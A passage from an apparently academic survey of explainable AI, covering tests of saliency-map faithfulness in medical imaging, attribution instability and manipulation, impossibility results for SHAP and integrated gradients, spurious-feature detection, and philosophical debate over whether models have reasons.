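Sadanandan and Behzadan next compared the heatmaps with outlines drawn pixel by pixel on 643 images. No heatmap method put more than 22% of its brightness inside the outline for any vision-language model. As a control, they ran the same measurements on Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Both classifiers did better with the true outlines than with shuffled ones on every measure, which shows that the measures can detect a map that points at the right place. However, the contrast with the vision-language models is limited, because one of the classifiers put only about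 21% of its brightness inside the outlines, roughly the same as the best MedGemma heatmaps.

Agreement with a radiologist is not quite faithfulness in any case, because a model may truly rely on the wrong part of the image. The third test addresses that directly:

1. Divide the X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 256 patches.
2. Fill one patch with a uniform grey and run the model again.
3. Record the drop in the model's margin for its answer, δ = m(original) − m(patch hidden).
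4. Repeat for every patch, which gives a map of how much each one mattered.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between this map and the attention heatmap.

For the original MedGemma, the correlation was −0.098, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.121 to −0.075. The fine-tuned versions gave −0.050 and −0.168, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, gave −0.117. These correlations are so weak that a doctor could not use the heatmap to find the patches that mattered, even by reading it in reverse. On another set of X-rays, the original MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive, at 0.061, but still too weak to be useful. Integrated gradients did no better than attention. It correlated negatively with the size of the change, ignoring direction, for all three MedGemma versions.

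Grey fill is open to the same objection as black fill in the MRI study. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills, but none gave a positive correlation. However, they report these correlations only for the vision-language models, so the classifier results support the localization measures but not this one.

LLaVA-RAD, which specialises in radiology, seemed to do better, with a correlation of +0.137. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches could hardly change anything. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so three patches that lower the margin by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 when hidden rank the same as three that lower it by 1, 2 and 3. LLaVA-RAD's heatmap agreed slightly with the order of effects that were close to zero, and an accurate explanation of most of its answers would have been that the image made no difference.

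A heatmap that highlights the wrong region does not prove that the model relied on that region. CheXagent is a chest X-ray model that does not expose the attention weights used to make such heatmaps. On one dataset, greying out the radiologist's box reduced the model's margin much more than greying out a random box of the same size. On the other, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

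### Unstable, conflicting and rigged explanations

An explanation is unstable if a slight change to the input changes its scores a lot. One measure, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in these scores across slightly altered copies of an image. In Zimmermann and Loho's comparison on VGG16, it ranged from 0.28 for their own method to 5.51 for LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, applied near the start of the network. LayerCAM's value was 2.66 when it was applied deeper in the network.

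A stable map is not necessarily faithful to the model. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.375 in one setting was among the most stable results in the comparison, but a map that ignored both the model and the image would score zero, which is perfect stability. An unstable map can also be correct, because when small changes in the input make the model's output rise and fall sharply, an accurate gradient must change sharply too.

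Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. The four sets of scores for the brake all rank the obstacle first, but methods agree less on larger models. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and others compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. A developer with something to hide can therefore choose which explanation to show. Günther and colleagues cite researchers who went further and built models whose explanations would always look harmless.

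Someone could do this with SHAP. Suppose a lender's model has two on/off inputs: x1, the applicant was born abroad, and x2, the applicant filled in the foreign-language version of the form. The two inputs agree in every real application, and both are on for half of the applicants. The model refuses anyone born abroad, so its output is f = x1. The usual form of SHAP treats the inputs as independent, so it also runs the model on made-up applicants with one input on and the other off. For an applicant with both on, the place of birth gets a score of 0.5 and the form gets 0.

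Now the lender changes the model's output for the two combinations that never occur, so that it equals x2 for both. Every real applicant gets the same decision as before. But when SHAP is given only x1, it averages f(1,1) = 1 with f(1,0) = 0 and gets 0.5, the same as the baseline. When it is given only x2, it gets 1. The score for place of birth falls to 0, and the form's score rises to 0.5. The new scores correctly describe the new function, but they differ from the old ones only because of outputs that no applicant will ever receive. Günther and colleagues rely on the same freedom to change unused outputs when they prove that SHAP can be uninformative for correlated features.

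### Scores that do no better than guessing

It might seem that better methods could avoid all this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that for a large family of methods there is a limit. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near the input. They apply the result to two tasks:

- *Recourse:* would raising this feature, such as an applicant's income, raise the output or lower it?
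- *Spurious features:* does changing this feature, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, affect the output at all?

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

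One feature is enough to show the problem. Let x be an applicant's income, rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Compare two models:

- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B climbs from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls by 2 for each unit of x, so that it is down to 1 at x = 1 and still falling.

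Income gets a score of +1 under both models, even though a higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The score depends on how far the output has moved from the baseline, but the applicant wants to know how the output would change if their income rose.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, showing that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. They make two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine the behaviour in the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this. If the model is known to be linear, the second assumption fails, and the scores do reveal its behaviour.

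The theorem treats the user's judgement as a statistical test. Suppose she reads the score and answers "raises" or "lowers". Call her chance of being right about a model that rises her specificity, and her chance of being right about a model that falls her sensitivity, each for the worst model of its kind. Then for every rule she could apply to the scores:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "lowers" with probability τ already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ.

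This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined other cases. For very simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve, they prove that at x = 1, for suitable baselines, the sign of the score contradicts the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the model's actual response with what the score suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the models there were simpler, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

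### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues' test of whether an explanation is informative is broader, since it does not depend on what the user wants to know. In symbols, F is the set of functions that the model could be, and the prediction f(x₀) and the explanation E(f, x₀) each narrow it:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

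An explanation that someone invented without looking at the model leaves the second set equal to the first. So does one that merely repeats the prediction, although it is perfectly faithful. Ruling out a few functions is not enough either, because the ones that remain might still be able to do almost anything. The measure that Günther and colleagues use is called Rademacher complexity:

R_n(F) = average of [ the largest value, over g in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

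To compute it, draw n inputs at random and toss a coin for each to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in F whose outputs best match the labels, and average the quality of the match over many draws. If F contains only one function, the result is 0, because the coin tosses cancel out. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the result is 1, since some function fits any labels perfectly. An explanation is informative if

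R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict)

If the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient together identify the function exactly, so the complexity drops to 0 and the gradient is informative. But if the model could also have tiny, steep ripples along the line, the gradient at x₀ might belong to a ripple. Whichever function best fits the coin-toss labels can then be bent slightly in a minute region around x₀ so that its gradient there matches the explanation. With probability 1, this region can be small enough to miss all n inputs, so the fit is as good as before and the complexity does not change. The gradient is therefore uninformative by this measure, even though the ripples may be too small to see on a graph. The same argument applies to the set of all differentiable functions.

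SHAP's calculation at x₀ also uses inputs far from x₀. Decision trees of unlimited depth can fit any labels using regions so small that they barely affect this calculation, so SHAP fails the test for such trees.

The definition is deliberately easy to meet, since any drop in complexity counts, however small. Günther and colleagues also cannot yet say how much information a practical task requires. Their negative results are therefore stronger than their positive ones.

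### Adding a guarantee, or asking the model

One remedy is a guarantee that the model is simple. For gradients, this means a known limit on the slope and a number β such that the slope changes by at most β times the distance moved. After a step of length h, the output then differs from the gradient's prediction by at most βh²/2. For example, if the slope is 3 and β is 2, raising the feature by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.29 and 0.31. Without a value for β, the gradient doesn't support a prediction for any fixed step.

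The guarantee can also come with the explanation. A developer might certify that within a distance r of the input the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate, which makes the gradient informative even if the model behaves erratically elsewhere. Rules that hold throughout a region work too. An anchor is a rule of the form "whenever these features have these values, the label is usually the same", and its precision is how often that is true. For the brake, with each input on half the time, "there is an obstacle" has a precision of 0.75, and "there is an obstacle and the speed is high" has a precision of 1. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with a precision of 1 is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth, as long as inputs can fall in the region it covers. An anchor with lower precision is not informative for these trees, because the exceptions could be anywhere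 in the region.

If an explanation shows the nearest input with a different label, every input closer to the original must have the original's label. Most software searches only for some nearby input with a different label, so closer inputs may also have a different label.

Someone with a definite question can often skip the explanation and query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for spurious features. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature. The user tries n random values within a distance δ and reports an effect if any of them moves the output by more than a threshold based on ε. She never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

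1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features that can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Knowing L does not solve the problem for SHAP or integrated gradients, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

An engineer who suspects that the brake's detector responds to tail lights can edit the lights out of a few hundred pictures of stopped cars, run the detector on both versions, and count how often x1 switches off. The edited pictures must still look like something the car's camera could record, or she will be measuring the effect of her editing.

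## Does a plausible explanation show that the decision is right?

A saliency map can accompany a wrong decision even when it depends on the model and highlights a sensible part of the image, as when the brake's detector mistakes a shadow on the road for an obstacle. A driver could use the map to spot such mistakes only if maps for wrong decisions tended to look less sensible than maps for right ones. Researchers can measure whether they do.

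### Wrong flags at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues measured this for chest X-rays. They trained two models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with one of 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

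A model flags a finding when its score passes a threshold. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a reliable sign of a wrong flag would be very useful. One candidate was anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total brightness inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

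If the chest covers half the image and holds 80% of the brightness, E is 1.6. A map that spreads its brightness evenly has an E of 1.

The other main candidate was the decision margin, which needs no explanation at all:

m = logit(p) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's probability for the finding and t is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.25 gives a margin of 0.29, and a probability of 0.5 gives 1.39.

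To compare the candidates, Chapagai and colleagues used the failure-detection AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. They also fitted a detector on half of the NIH test patients, using the margin and the agreement between the model's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. They then checked how much the detector's AUROC changed when they added enrichment. The results for flagged findings were:

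| Model and site | AUROC of enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.484 | +0.0022 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.487 | −0.0087 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.0233 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | +0.0002 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | +0.0048 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.0017 |

Enrichment scored close to chance in every setting except the convolutional network in Hanoi. The margin's scores were modest but consistently better, between 0.646 and 0.685 in five of the six settings and 0.607 in the other. Adding enrichment raised the score by at most 0.0048, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 in any setting.

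Both models passed the weight-randomization test, so their maps depended on what the models had learned, but the maps did not show which flags were wrong.

One reason is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. The convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong flags.

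In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector worse, even though enrichment contained some information about the convolutional network's errors. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate such flags as less likely to be correct. In Hanoi, however, the more concentrated maps tended to belong to correct flags. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so Grad-CAM was not the cause.

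The reversal may be due more to the mix of findings than to any one disease. Within a single finding, enrichment was typically close to chance at both sites (a median of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi). If most of one hospital's flags are for a finding that the model usually gets right and whose evidence fills the chest, enrichment will look informative there even if it can't distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones for that finding. A hospital adopting a model doesn't know this mix in advance.

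In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's 1,160 flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins would have reduced this to 42.1%, or about 244 of the 580 kept. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it only to 50.3%, or about 292. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag (64.8% wrong versus 63.6%).

The study does not rule out better uses of saliency maps. Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility, since a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as high as one that highlights the right one. The NIH labels came from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong in the NIH data were probably real findings that the labels missed. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps. They also found that with labelled cases from the new hospital, enrichment could help detect missed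 findings, raising the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three settings, but it still did not significantly help with wrong flags.

### The right features in the wrong rule

A map of an X-ray shows where the model found its evidence, but nobody can write down the complete rule that the model should be following. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, used a legal problem in which the correct rule is known. A fictional welfare benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

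1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The patient is an in-patient and the hospital is less than 50 miles away, or the patient is an out-patient and it is at least 50 miles away.

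Steging and colleagues generated applicants with 12 relevant features and 52 noise features, and trained small neural networks to decide who was eligible. Half of the applicants in each training set were eligible. The ineligible applicants usually failed several conditions in the "multiple-fault" sets, as might happen in real data, but each failed exactly one in the "single-fault" sets.

The difference matters because a network can reject an applicant who fails several conditions by noticing any one of them. On multiple-fault data, knowing only four of the six conditions is enough for an accuracy of 98.95%. Steging and colleagues therefore built special tests in which every condition held except the one under examination, so that this condition alone decided the answer. The table gives the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer, in per cent:

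| Training data | Multiple-fault test | Single-fault test | Age and gender test | Patient and distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-fault, 2,400 cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| Single-fault, 2,400 cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| Multiple-fault, 50,000 cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| Single-fault, 50,000 cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The network trained on 50,000 multiple-fault cases was the most accurate on the multiple-fault test, but it got more than a third of the answers wrong when eligibility depended on the sixth condition.

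SHAP exposed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 multiple-fault cases. In scores averaged over 500 applicants, gender and patient type were not among the top 20 features, and distance scored about the same as noise. But when the network was trained on 50,000 cases, patient type and distance scored high and the noise features scored low. Gender still scored low, which would not worry an expert, because gender matters only for applicants aged 60 to 64. The LIME explanations that Steging and colleagues examined did not contradict the SHAP results. Someone who relied on these explanations could have concluded that the network had learned the law.

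A simplified version of the sixth condition shows how this can happen. Suppose the other five conditions hold, half of the patients are in-patients, and half of the applicants live near the hospital. Knowing only the patient type, or only the distance, leaves the chance of eligibility at 0.5, but knowing both determines whether the applicant is eligible. SHAP therefore divides the remaining 0.5 equally, so each feature gets a score of +0.25 for an eligible applicant and −0.25 for an ineligible one. A network that had learned the condition backwards would accept only distant in-patients and nearby out-patients. Its scores would also have a size of 0.25 for both features, so a chart of average sizes would look the same as for a correct network, even though this one gets every case wrong.

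This experiment used artificial data and very small networks. Its special tests are still practical in other fields because they do not require knowing the whole rule. An expert who is sure of a single condition can build cases where the right decision depends on it and count the network's mistakes.

### Plausibility as a goal

Researchers often judge an explanation method by its plausibility, comparing its maps with regions people marked as important. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 181 papers with quantitative evaluations, 68 of which used this criterion. It argues against doing so, partly because the marked regions are the wrong standard. They show how a person would decide, so if a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map gets a low plausibility score.

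Choosing explanation methods for their plausibility can also increase the number of misleading explanations, which the paper defines as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. The paper compared 16 methods on models that graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average also produced misleading maps more often. Some of the methods were not very faithful, so the same might not happen among faithful methods alone.

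The paper also proves a limit on how much such explanations can help a person working with a model. It assumes that the person either accepts the model's answer or decides alone, and is more likely to accept the answer when the explanation is plausible. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the two together cannot be more accurate than the better of them alone.

For example, suppose the model is right 80% of the time and a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is right. If she accepts 82% of the model's answers regardless of whether they are correct, the team's accuracy is

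0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 78.2%

Now suppose the explanations lead her to accept 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. She still accepts 82% overall, but the team's accuracy becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) × 0.7 = 84.6%

Explanations help a doctor decide which of a model's flags to accept only if they are less convincing when the model is wrong. In most of Chapagai and colleagues' settings, enrichment barely differed between right and wrong flags, so it would give her little help with that decision.

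Plausibility can still be useful if someone first measures how well it tracks correctness. For the 16 methods on brain scans, the paper reports low to moderate correlations, around 0.3 to 0.4, between a map's plausibility and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The reversal between NIH and Hanoi suggests that a developer would have to repeat the measurement at each hospital.

Developers can also train a model to produce plausible saliency maps, in the hope that it will rely on the right evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothes placed on unrelated backgrounds. They gave the training pictures a spurious feature (a coloured patch, a type of background or a tint) that tended to go with a particular label. They penalised some networks during training when their maps highlighted areas outside the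 clothes. Others also trained on copies of the pictures that showed only the clothes.

When the spurious feature no longer matched the label, the map penalties raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, even though they increased the share of importance that the maps placed on the clothes by up to 14 points. Training on the clothes alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less well for tints, because cutting out the background does not remove a tint from the clothes. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that agreement with human outlines is not enough to show that the training worked.

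### Finding spurious features

An *implausible* explanation can be more useful, because it gives people something to investigate. LIME gave the word "Posting" a high score in the newsgroup classifier, which led people to a flaw in the training data. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier of horses and cars using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The resulting maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

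Researchers have continued to use attributions to find such problems. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses methods based on the same technique to examine models that learn without labels, and reports that many of them also make accurate predictions for the wrong reasons. This matters because developers build many other systems on such models.

However, an explanation that highlights a watermark does not show that the model uses it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermark.

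The networks from the first version had learned to use the watermark, since their AUROC for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with either animal. But five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network.

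Clark and colleagues call for re-examining earlier successes, including the horse watermark. Their results weaken the map as evidence but do not affect the test with the car, because pasting in the watermark changed the classifier's answer. A highlighted feature is a good reason to run such a test.

Someone has to suspect the feature before they can run the test. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white marker to the corner of every car image in a training set of cars and cats. On marked test images, the brightest point of the map falls on the marker 96% of the time for gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. The textbook warns that such tools can reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check". But on test images without the marker, Grad-CAM's brightest point is still in that corner 92% of the time. An engineer who had never heard of the marker might well wonder why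 the map highlighted an empty corner.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also tested less obvious cases. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as defective only if adding the feature to other X-rays made the network assign them to that age group more than 85% of the time.

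Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For tagged X-rays, the defective network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from a normal network, which did not use the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Someone looking for the tag would often find it highlighted in the maps of a network that ignored it. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background. In a related experiment, people who were not told about possible spurious features did not reliably reject the defective models with any type of explanation.

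Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps did not reveal the defect when the X-rays had no tag, but their figures are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, maps from the defective and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. The maps did differ, but an engineer with only one network could not tell what the difference meant.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison between networks that rely on a spurious feature and networks that do not. For each feature, they trained 100 networks of each kind on simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of network an explanation came from, and tested it on networks it had not seen. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72%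 for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. On images that lacked the feature but belonged to the class that the feature had marked, its accuracy rose to 84%, 90% and 86%, respectively.

The heatmaps therefore contained information about the defect, though Cardozo and colleagues note that people often cannot see it. Their classifier had also learned from 70 networks known to rely on the feature in question, an advantage that an engineer usually lacks.

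More recent methods also compare maps or internal representations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team on models that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. By comparing maps for the disease with maps for sex and race, the team found that the models used cues to both, although people could not see them in the scans. *ICON decomposition* (2026) distinguishes a network that relies on the view through a microscope lens from one that does not, by measuring how much this concept matters in the network's last layers. Both methods can reveal a dependence that nobody could spot in a single heatmap, but only on an attribute or concept that someone has thought to include.

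An engineer can confirm the suspicion by editing the feature, as with the tail lights in the brake's pictures. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, lists two alternatives, breaking the feature's link with the label or comparing images of the same tissue made under different conditions. If a model gives a different diagnosis when a laboratory scans the same slide on another machine, the disease cannot have caused the change.

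## Can a model have reasons, and who owes them?

Philosophers of action use "reason" in two senses, and neither means the same as "cause". Finding that a model relies on a hospital tag or a certain scanner therefore does not by itself show that this feature is the model's reason for its answer.

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an act. The harm that tetracycline does to young children's teeth is a normative reason not to prescribe it to them, even if the doctor doesn't know about the harm.

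A *motivating reason* is a consideration that the agent took to favour the act, whether or not it is true. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron. The belief still explains why eating spinach seemed a good idea to them.

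A *cause* is anything that helps bring the act about, such as activity in a region of the brain, whether or not anyone thinks it counts in favour of the act.

A driver who brakes because she mistakes a shadow for a lorry has a motivating reason but no normative one, since the road is clear. The pattern of light that misled her is a cause of her braking. If the same shadow triggers an automatic brake, there is again a cause and no normative reason, but it is less clear whether the brake has a motivating reason.

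### The case for reasons in models

Baum and colleagues think that people need to know a model's motivating reasons to take responsibility for decisions based on its advice. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager choosing three applicants for the next round. He puts April on his list because of her work experience, her grades from Yale and a foreign language, but the company's software leaves her out. The software may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision to keep her or drop her would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he would therefore not be directly responsible for it.

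If Herbert knew the software's reasons, he could find out where the disagreement lies. It might be about a fact he can look up, such as how much experience April has, or about what the facts count for. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree, and also as a sign of poor character. Herbert agrees about the degree, but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. To settle the matter, he needs to know how much weight each fact had and which role it played, because a fact that cancels a reason, which philosophers call a disabler, is different from a reason on the other side.

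Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as a model's motivating reason if it plays the right role in determining the recommendation, even if the model isn't aware of anything. To find these reasons, they suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs and whose reasons people can read. LIME already fits a simple model around one input, and they regard its results as a good starting point for a reason explanation.

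Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, starts from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Zerilli applies this to neural networks in three steps:

1. People assess human decisions from short statements of belief and purpose. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives two or three considerations, and nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains.
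2. Brains are as hard to read as neural networks. A network that does a person's job should therefore meet the same standard of explanation, unless there is some special reason for a stricter one.
3. An explanation meets that standard if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs. Successful predictions also confirm that the factors it names were really at work.

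Zerilli's example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME highlighted the snow, and Zerilli reads this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, which anyone who knows about wolves can reject. Zerilli claims only that something in the network plays a role similar to a belief, not that the network literally has beliefs. An explanation of this kind gives people who already know the standards of the field what they need to judge a decision, but it does not show that the decision is right.

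Existing attribution methods often fail these tests. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted how a model would respond to a small change about as well as guessing. A highlighted patch of snow also doesn't establish the general rule that Zerilli reads into it, unless adding snow to pictures of huskies changes the label. Attribution scores also don't show the roles that Herbert needs to know. Haufe and colleagues' suppressor variable had a score of −2 because the model used it to correct another measurement. A reader could easily mistake the variable for a reason against a high value, just as Herbert might mistake a disabler for a reason against April.

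### Graff's reply

Better methods might fix those problems, but Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the idea that explainable AI can give reasons at all. Graff considers two families of theories about what a reason explanation is, and argues that neither fits the methods used on black-box models.

In the first family, a reason explanation refers to the states that cause or dispose an agent to act. These states involve a motivating reason only if the agent also takes something to count in favour of the act. Graff argues that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to this attitude.

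Baum and colleagues can reply that their definition requires only the right role in producing the output, not the attitude. That reply is consistent but makes the claim much weaker. Dennett applies the intentional stance even to thermostats, and in this thin sense a cold room gives a thermostat a reason to turn on the heating. Calling something "the model's reason" then only describes how it influenced the output.

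In the second family, a reason explanation shows why the decision seemed worthwhile to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about those reasons accurately. This kind of explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which Graff argues black-box models do not have.

Herbert could answer such questions. If someone asked why a foreign language counts in April's favour, he might say that the company has clients abroad, and then explain why those clients matter. Zerilli discusses a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. If someone asks why age at first arrest counts, the only answer may be that it was correlated with reoffending in the training data, and the same answer applies to every other feature. Zerilli concedes that the goals of such networks are "somewhat trivial". It is easier to give reasons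 for a chess program's moves because they serve a recognisable aim. People can explain a knight's move by the threat it creates. Graff's second objection is therefore strongest against classifiers, which are also the models that attribution methods are usually applied to.

Graff concludes that it is better to treat the results of these methods as causal explanations, because talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much. Zerilli could accept this with little change to his position, since he allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would do just as well if it were brief and had good predictive power.

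Zerilli's comparison with human brains is also disputed. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and AI decisions are not equally opaque, because people who state their reasons often adjust their later conduct to fit them. If Herbert tells an applicant that she lacked experience, he will find it awkward to hire someone less experienced the following week. A LIME chart doesn't change how the model it describes makes later decisions.

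### Building the reasons in

Stated reasons can constrain a system if its builders make its actions depend on them. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose such a design for AI agents, including ones that run on language models. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit reasons to determine which types of action are permissible. The original agent then chooses a specific action that serves its goal, and a guard blocks that action if it does not fit any permissible type. An overseer, either a person or a committee, corrects the system by stating what it should have done and why.

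The moral module holds its reasons as default rules with an order of priority. A default rule applies unless a conflicting rule outranks it. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that starts with two rules:

1. If information is private, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. (This outranks rule 1.)

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so rule 1 applies and the system does nothing. The overseer objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module gains another rule:

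3. If there is a foreseeable risk of harm, report it. (This also outranks rule 1.)

Suppose the patient also asks the system not to intervene. Rules 2 and 3 conflict, and nobody has ranked them, so the module lets the agent choose either course. If the agent tries to report the risk by phone, the guard can stop any call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

Anyone who reads these three rules can see that they allow the system to leave a patient in danger, and can object before it happens. That is an advantage over explaining the agent's behaviour afterwards. But the agent's choice between reporting and staying silent is as opaque as before. The rules are also useless if the system does not classify the message as a threat of self-harm, just as the car's brake is useless if its detector misses the obstacle. Two proof-of-concept versions exist, but Jahn and colleagues have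 not yet evaluated the full design.

Jahn and colleagues treat the system as if it were a moral agent, without taking a position on whether it is one. In practice, the rules are the reasons of the people who wrote and corrected them. Those people can explain why preventing harm matters more than privacy, and a patient harmed by a bad rule would expect them to answer for it.

### The refused loan

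The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, asks what such people owe to someone affected by a decision. Suppose someone scans a bank loan officer's brain while he decides to refuse a loan. The scan might correctly show that a certain region helped cause the refusal, but the applicant would not learn from it whether the refusal was acceptable.

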